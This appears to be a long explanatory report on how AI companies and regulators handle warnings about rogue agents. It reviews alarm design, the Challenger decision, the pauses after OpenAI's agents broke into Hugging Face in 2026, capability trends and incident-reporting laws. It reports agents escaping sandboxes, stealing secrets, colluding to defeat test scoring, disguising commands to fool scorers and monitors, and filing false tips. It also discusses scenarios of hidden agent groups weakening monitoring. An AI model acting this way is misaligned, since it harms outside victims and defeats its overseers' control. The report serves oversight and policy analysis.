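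This resembles normalisation of deviance in one respect, because an accepted violation made further violations more common. But Vaughan described people whose judgement changed over several years, while these agents may simply have copied an example. Catching a cheat does not contain the problem if other agents can still read it, so staff who dismiss the first case as trivial may soon face many more.

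### Keeping people alert

Tuning a monitor to raise fewer false alarms can make it miss real cases. AISI repeatedly adjusted its monitor for cheating to reduce false alarms, and warns that the monitor may miss some cases, so its published cheating rates are minimum estimates. This tradeoff is reasonable for a survey of how often models cheat, but riskier for a monitor that has to stop an attack.

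A graded alarm keeps the doubtful cases without making them all equally urgent. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested alarms that used colours or spoken words to show how likely a problem was. Volunteers steered a moving target while watching for faults, and the graded alarms helped them divide their attention between the two tasks. In an AI company, a possible shortcut on a coding test could go into a daily summary, while evidence of an agent outside its sandbox could trigger an immediate call. Someone would still have to review the low-graded alerts together, or the company would repeat the FAA's mistake of dismissing close encounters one at a time.

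Stating a probability also seems to help. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, some students saw the chance of frost as well as the computer's advice. With the threshold at 20%, seeing the chance of frost raised their compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night. Showing the probability worked better than raising the threshold to avoid false alarms.

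Showing people a probability without advice can make them less likely to act when they should. In an earlier version of the task, salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 17%. Students who saw only the forecast and the probability salted less often than others when the chance was between 17% and 23%, presumably because it looked low. Adding a recommendation largely avoided this. An alert to an AI company's staff could likewise give a 5% chance that an agent has escaped and recommend stopping the run, since a delay does much less harm than a break-in.

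A figure of 5% is believable only if there is a record of how earlier alerts turned out. Feedback to the people who check and report problems could supply that record and keep them interested. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006). Lack of feedback was the most common deterrent to reporting, named by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses. These answers show what staff believe deters them, but the survey did not test whether more feedback would produce more reports.

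Experiments support feedback on detection more directly. In a 2007 follow-up to the luggage study, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. An AI company could similarly add known dangerous transcripts to the queue and tell reviewers straight away which ones they had missed. Managers could also use the results to see how attention changes as the number of minor alerts grows.

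These methods mainly address fatigue. To counter normalisation, a company can write down beforehand which behaviour must stop a run, so that staff don't have to decide each time whether it still looks serious. NASA tried something like this in July 1985, when it placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, but it then waived the constraint for every flight up to and including *Challenger*'s last.

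## How a warning becomes a decision, and how quickly

A warning is most likely to prevent an attack if it is specific and reaches somebody willing to act on it. The political scientist Erik Dahl drew this conclusion in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by comparing successful attacks with failed ones. He separates strategic warning, such as knowing that a group wants to kill Americans, from tactical warning, such as knowing the target, the time or the people involved. Strategic warning is common but rarely stops an attack by itself.

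One of his comparisons is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway. Before both, intelligence officers gave their commanders relevant information. The commanders in 1941 were not receptive to a warning of a carrier raid on Hawaii, whereas Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the forecast for Midway. That forecast was also unusually precise, partly because of a simple test. Codebreakers knew the Japanese target only as "AF". To check whether AF was Midway, they had the base there radio that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon reported in a message that AF was short of water, which confirmed the target.

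Dahl also compares the September 11 attacks and the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa with a failed 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks. In that case, an FBI informant inside the group told investigators its planned targets. *The Plots that Failed* (2011) examines 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets. Analysts rarely stop such plots by piecing scattered clues together. According to START, an American consortium of terrorism researchers, Dahl found that collecting precise intelligence matters more than imagination or better analysis.

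If he is right, thousands of vague reports about AI agents may be less useful than one precise observation that reaches the right person. METR's May 2026 report was a strategic warning because it described the general danger of rogue deployments. OpenAI's on-call staff had a tactical warning about one particular test on 27 June, but its precision was not enough, and they advised that the run need not stop.

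According to Copple, American intelligence also gave clear warnings of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but presidents and defence officials mostly failed to recognise the warnings because they were pursuing other policies.

Dahl's comparison has limits. Knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge impartially how receptive a leader was, and leaders find precise warnings easier to believe, so his two conditions are not independent. Strategic warning may matter more than the comparison suggests, since Nimitz was already at war and had reason to fear another surprise. A list of failed plots also leaves out those the plotters quietly abandoned.

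### The night before Challenger's launch

The engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* gave NASA managers a specific warning directly, but they could not prove they were right. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a telephone conference with NASA. The forecast for the next morning was close to freezing. They feared that the rubber seals, which had suffered damage for years, would stiffen in the cold and close the joints too slowly. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest flight so far.

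The engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts. After the coldest flight, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had seen a lot of soot behind a seal, a sign that hot gas had got past it. But a flight at 75°F (24°C) had also left soot, so NASA managers questioned whether temperature was the cause. Boisjoly said he could not quantify the danger and knew only that cold was "away from goodness".

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later the company recommended launching. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the disagreement.

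Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that a contractor normally had to show that a flight was safe, but at the meeting that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe.

The data supported the engineers' case better than their charts did, because they had not compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in the main joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 0.4%. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) estimated a 13% chance of a disastrous seal failure at 31°F, the approximate temperature that morning, and 2% at 60°F. On those figures, waiting for a 60°F day was worthwhile if the delay did less than about a tenth as much harm as losing the shuttle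 and its crew.

The statisticians had three years and knew which variable to examine. Mulloy's objection also had some basis, since Thiokol had approved earlier flights despite seal damage. Diane Vaughan argues in her history of the decision that the managers were applying NASA's normal standard, which required engineers to support their claims with numbers. That standard is reasonable for choosing a design but dangerous for deciding whether to wait a day, because even weak evidence of a disaster can justify a short delay.

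### Deciding beforehand what to do

Roberta Wohlstetter's advice after studying Pearl Harbor was to arrange beforehand actions that suit ambiguous signals. For an AI company, this could mean agreeing which behaviour triggers which response, naming a person who can stop a run, and having some steps cheap enough to take on weak evidence. If p is the chance that the danger is real and L is the loss if nobody acts, it is worth adding a further step when

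p > extra cost / (extra share of the loss prevented × L)

Suppose that L is 10,000 and the company has four possible steps (all the numbers are invented):

| Step | Extra cost | Extra share of the loss prevented | Worth adding if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the records and have a second team read them | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Pause the run | 20 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Pause every run of the same test | 200 | 30% | 6.7% |
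| Stop all work with the model and lock away its copies | 1,000 | 15% | 67% |

A 0.5% chance of danger is enough to justify pausing a run, although nearly all such pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. If the company had to choose between carrying on and taking all four steps at once, the chance of danger would have to be about 13% to justify acting.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity that sets off a severe alert unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Boisjoly thought it should be. The staff of 27 June knew that their alert was genuine, so if it counted as severe, they should have paused the run under this rule.

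On 19 July, in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of a machine outside their own environment. Pausing the test half an hour after the alert would have prevented both, but responders could have done that only if they had already known which test to pause.

The person with authority to stop a run needs a deputy at night and on weekends, and there also needs to be a rule for restarting one. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again.

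### What stopped after July 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work after the July disclosures:

| Company | What stopped | When | Position when the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, the test behind the intrusion | 19–20 July | Still off on 26 August |
| OpenAI | All work with the family of research models involved | By 23 July, except one copy stopped on 29 July | Copies in restricted storage |
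| OpenAI | Training and use of the main research model and models derived from it | 25 July | Restarts only case by case |
| Anthropic | Its own cyber evaluations | 23 July | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After the incidents | Running again by 31 August, under new rules |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | After the incidents | Most running again after several weeks, some still paused |

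Neither company reported stopping model development altogether. At OpenAI, responders began stopping runs on the day of the alert, but they took ten days to find and shut down the last copy from the model family. Authority to stop a model is of limited use if nobody knows where all its copies are running. OpenAI is developing tools to halt runs across the company by test or type of agent.

OpenAI's new incident plan is supposed to define which behaviour requires escalation, such as attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI staff had seen both in May. The plan will also settle who can pause work, notify victims and approve a restart. Severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Much of this was still unfinished in August.

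Anthropic asked partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task is solvable, and use a live monitor to end any run that goes out of bounds. It also began tightening the criteria its reviewers use to dismiss a warning about a training environment. In April, it had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month as a precaution, because faults were outpacing its reviews. During the freeze it flagged problems in over 10% of the environments. This shows that a company can pause at least part of its work for a long time on evidence short of a disaster.

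Governments mostly asked questions and proposed laws. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September, 51 days after the announcement. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and said the company was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour.

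ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports two other responses that week. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, members disagreed about slowing down. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried about losing ground to China, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China would let rogue agents operate freely in its tightly controlled society. Hawley suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify.

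The AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Inquiries like these may reveal what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, but they are too slow to stop an attack that lasts three days.

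### Whether the next warning will be as clear

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots. Next time, we may not be so lucky." Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has argued in more detail that such a clear warning may not come again.

In July, more than 1,000 agents cooperated on long projects to defeat the scoring of their test. Cotra points out that six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. In August, she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as they arrived.

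The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Even so, about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained a command that an agent had disguised as a different one. The disguises they found were fairly obvious, but Cotra notes that more extensive ones might have been harder to detect. Later agents could use similar methods against human investigators, and companies could play down what they find. OpenAI, however, saw no tampering that affected the records its graders and monitors ultimately use, and little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

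Investigators may also lose one of their best sources of evidence, the written reasoning that let them establish the agents' motives. A senator asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could not clearly interpret, and he answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model produce reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand.

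The best case against Cotra's pessimism is that the industry learned quickly. OpenAI's disclosure led within days to the discovery of the fault in Irregular's test environment. Companies then paused tests, added live monitors and let outside evaluators into their offices. Other industries have also become safer by publicising failures and fixing their causes.

Some of the causes also look fixable. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for its public products, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100. Anthropic's experiments with a model it deliberately trained to cheat suggest that flawed training contributes to the behaviour. If so, fixing the training would reduce the danger even when monitors miss something.

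Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, object to the idea of a warning about runaway AI. They argue that the hacks mainly show poor security, and that talk of "rogue models" shifts responsibility from companies to their products. This is a fair criticism of how the companies isolated their tests, but poor isolation does not explain why agents continued after recognising that an attack was outside their task. Better security would be needed on either view.

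There is good evidence that companies can repair a fault once somebody has found it. But Cotra is concerned about agents that leave fewer traces, and quick repairs to visible faults do not test that concern. Even after Anthropic had begun its searches, its monitoring missed the August visa applications. Cotra's forecast, though, extrapolates from one large jump, and nobody knows whether another will follow. A better test would be to hide misbehaviour deliberately and measure how much of it the monitors catch, as METR's researcher did inside Anthropic. If the monitors caught a smaller share with each new model, that would support Cotra.

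### How much AI improves during a delay

A slow decision is more costly if the systems it concerns are improving quickly. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Over a delay of t days it would therefore grow by a factor of

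2^(t / 110)

OpenAI took about 55 days from first seeing its agents behave in forbidden ways to linking them to the Hugging Face intrusion. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in that time, which is half its doubling time.

| Delay | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5.5 hours, from the alert of 19 July to the first stopped runs | 0.1% |
| 55 days, from the first observation to the link | 1.4 times |
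| 7 months, until Anthropic found its January incident | 3.8 times |
| 1 year, for example to pass a law | 10 times |

On this trend, a model that could do a 10-hour task at the start of the 55 days would have a successor that could do a 14-hour task by the end. The danger may not have grown by the same factor, because the horizon doesn't measure a model's willingness to break rules, and a small gain in ability could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what an attack requires. Ability also rises in steps as companies train new versions, rather than steadily.

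The trend seems fairly reliable for the tasks METR uses. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That would leave the 55-day figure between about 1.4 and 1.5. The time horizons were much less certain, and one possible bias that the analysis could not test might also change the doubling time.

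AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI show far shorter time horizons on real research, and slower growth between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. If time horizons on such work doubled every eight months, they would grow by a factor of only about 1.2 in 55 days.

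The trend could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In a faster scenario, the horizon would double every 1.8 months (55 days).

The calculation is most useful for deciding how often to revise a safeguard. If a company reviewed its thresholds for stopping a run only annually, then on METR's trend it would end each year applying them to models with ten times the horizon of those at the start. Monthly reviews would limit the growth between reviews to about 20%.

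The delay at OpenAI probably also caused harm more directly. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents had their first message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Intervening in late May might have kept some of this behaviour out of the model, though perhaps not all of it, because OpenAI thinks the behaviour arose partly from training agents to work together with an approved tool.

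## What companies must report under the laws in force

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California and the European Union already had laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials concluded that the attack was not reportable under state law. Laws much like California's take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The US federal government wants developers to disclose incidents immediately, but no general federal statute requires them to.

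The main duties fall on the makers of very large models. The American laws apply to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems.

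| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of the system | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
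| What counts | Serious harm; under the Code of Practice, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | The same four |
| Near misses | No | No | Only certain deception by a model | As in California | As in California |
| Internal testing | Disputed for unreleased models | Only trials in real-world conditions | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | As in California | As in California |
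| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | As in New York |
| Who receives the report | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
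| Who else may see it | No routine sharing of lessons with other developers | European Commission | Other parts of government, if officials choose | As in California | As in California |
| Who investigates | AI Office can demand documents and access to models | Provider, then national authorities | Office reviews reports; attorney general can sue | As in California | As in California, plus yearly outside audits of compliance from 2028 |

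The Illinois column is based on an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so the signed law may differ in some details. Its agency, starting date and definition of catastrophic risk match the summary of the signed law in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What counts in the three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

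- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

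A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

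Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first kind, even though the thieves could run the model wherever they liked. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates across incidents. An agent that did $600,000 of damage to each of 2,000 businesses in separate attacks would cause $1.2 billion in total, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

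The states differ more in their deadlines. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. All three states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

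When the reporting period starts may matter more than how many days it lasts. A company could argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until it has finished investigating and decided that the definition applies. A reasonable-belief test makes that argument harder, because the period starts when the facts are available. But neither rule helps if the people who have the facts don't understand them. For example, the responders who repaired OpenAI's package service on 5 July did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

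The reports can be very short. California's reporting form has to ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's requirements are the same. A developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. Two developers could therefore report break-ins from the same faulty test environment without naming it, and an official who read both reports might not see the connection.

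Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could give officials some information before harm occurs, but they cover only assessments the company has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty like this can encourage companies to assess less, or less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessment.

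The states differ on whether officials may share these summaries. California's law, reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, allows officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't give them similar permission to share the internal-use summaries, and it requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to staff who need to know. The Illinois bill is similar. New York allows its office to share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing because summaries of internal use may be the most likely source of information about national security risks.

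Employees are another possible source. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees working on critical safety risks if they disclose certain dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and under the Illinois bill the company's directors and officers must see the reports every quarter. Internal reporting of this kind might have brought OpenAI's May observation to its leaders. However, employees are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who has seen a few agents exchanging messages would have trouble meeting that standard.

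### Why California did not count the intrusion

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

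In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded more cautiously that the law arguably did not require a report. The attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident. They divided the definition of that kind into three elements.

The first is deception. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count as deceiving their developer. They might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. Outside investigators later strengthened the case for deception when they found disguised commands in the transcripts and concluded that the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that the scorer graded the test and was not one of the company's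 controls.

The second element is that the behaviour occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. This exception for tests is narrower than some descriptions of SB 53 suggest, because it does not cover everything that happens during an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. As KQED put it, the models "were told to hack" but "were not told to leave the building". The attack therefore probably meets this element.

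The third element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, so the agents' conduct was of the right type. But the damage was far below $1 billion or 50 serious injuries, and Arnold and Llerena think its connection to a future disaster on that scale is weak. They point out that most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the possible consequences of its actions.

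An incident is reportable only if all three elements are present. If a lawyer thought each was 70% likely to be met, and treated them as independent, the incident would have only about a 34% chance of being reportable (0.7³). The developer makes this judgement first, and can decide not to report without telling the state that it considered doing so. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that officials often need the information a report is supposed to provide before they can decide whether an incident involved deception or showed increased risk.

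A narrow threshold spares companies from reporting every cheating attempt, of which there could be thousands a day, and keeps a small state office from receiving more reports than it could read properly. But an autonomous attack on another company by hundreds of agents is far from routine, and a threshold that excludes it will exclude nearly all the incidents of 2026. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki posts or the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models either.

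Companies have other duties under SB 53 that do not depend on this definition. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, including models that get round oversight. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework even if no incident was reportable. It is hard to know whether these rules work in practice. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

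State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53.

### What counts in the European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*,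 the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the Code of Practice sets deadlines. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

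OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but it may not have been required to. Anselm Küsters, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the Act for two reasons. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI's test was internal, and the company never meant to release the model chiefly responsible. Küsters considers this gap structural, because developers carry out the most demanding tests before release.

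Herbosch and Bastians (2026) take the opposite view of this case in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. They argue that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

Whether an attack like this must be reported could depend partly on luck. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on public sale, so OpenAI was already the provider of a model on the market. Küsters's objection would be considerably stronger if the unreleased research model had acted alone. A reporting duty that depended on whether a model was on sale would make little sense as a warning system, since an unreleased model may be both more capable and less restricted than any released one.

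The exemption for testing in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it probably does not include the accidental escape of OpenAI's agents from a sandbox into the real world. The Commission could settle the question by issuing guidance, as Küsters recommends.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki posts, but would not give the date. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so neither the five-day nor the 15-day deadline clearly applied. The Act requires reports without undue delay, and the posts had appeared in the spring. Without the filing date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met that standard, even if the incident was reportable.

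The European authorities can do more with a report than the American states can. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to The Next Web. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the unit had only 36 staff when it received these powers.

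The EU says its rules already give regulators the tools they need, but Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far those powers extend over models that escape from tests. Even if the AI Office has jurisdiction, the AI Act does not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. The office may therefore learn what went wrong at one company without other developers hearing about it.

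The Article 73 duty for high-risk systems is separate from the one in Article 55. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not deal with general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report to national authorities within two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, ten days for deaths and 15 days for other serious incidents. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Until then, a company that sells a hiring tool or a medical device built on someone else's model has no duty under Article 73 to report that the product has gone wrong, though other product safety laws may apply.

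### What victims must report

The victim of a break-in may have reporting duties of its own. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires certain organisations to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These deadlines apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI system, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Data protection law also applies if personal data is involved. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would expand similar duties in the UK.

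These rules are stricter than the AI laws in one useful respect, because the victim doesn't need to know what attacked it before reporting. Hugging Face could not have filed a report about OpenAI's models on 16 July, because it didn't know they were responsible, but an organisation in its position could still report the break-in. However, the victim's report may go to a cybersecurity agency and the developer's to the AI Office, and somebody would still have to notice that both were about the same event.

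*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a patchwork of similar laws in the United States. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people about breaches that expose certain personal data, and federal laws add duties for industries such as healthcare and finance. These rules can apply to an AI developer, but they protect investors and the owners of the data. A developer would not have to report under these rules that a model had deceived it, if the deception neither exposed data nor affected the share price.

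Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the Associated Press reported, and has been subject to the rule for public companies since then. The rule might require it to disclose a very costly incident quickly. The rule probably would not have applied to the false tip sent to the Philadelphia police, which was alarming but unlikely to matter much to investors.

### What Washington asks for

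No federal law specifically targets developers of highly capable AI. Merken and Scarcella found in September that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly, unless the behaviour leads to a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under industry-specific rules. Congress is considering bills that would change this, including one that its sponsor described as a way to catch problems early and sound the alarm.

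In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must report incidents with their models immediately and promptly fix any damage. A few days later, Hoefer reports, it appointed Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design the process companies will use to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

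The word "must" has little legal force without a statute or regulation behind it, and a company that does not report has broken no general federal reporting law. The government can still put pressure on companies, for instance as a major customer, and a developer may be reluctant to ignore the White House. Until the process exists, companies have to guess what the task force counts as an incident.

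The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The practices define an incident much more broadly than the state laws do. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and in doing so undermines the rules or safeguards that its operator relies on to keep it within its task or under human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected.

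| | State laws | Federal voluntary practices |
|---|---|---|
| Must anyone suffer harm? | Yes, except for certain deception | No |
| Must the model deceive its developer? | Only for the kind that needs no harm | No |
| Must catastrophic risk increase? | Yes, if there is no harm | No |
| Do near misses count? | Only through the deception category | Yes, under a separate definition |
| Must a developer report? | Yes | No |

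The agents' secret message board at OpenAI would fit the federal definition even if the agents had never attacked anyone. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too, because the model crossed from a practice environment into a real government process. An event would not count as a control incident if an outsider tricked an agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions on a web page, because the outsider would be the primary cause. Separating attacks on a model from misbehaviour by the model itself should help analysts compare similar events, but it may be difficult early on, when nobody yet knows why an agent acted as it did.

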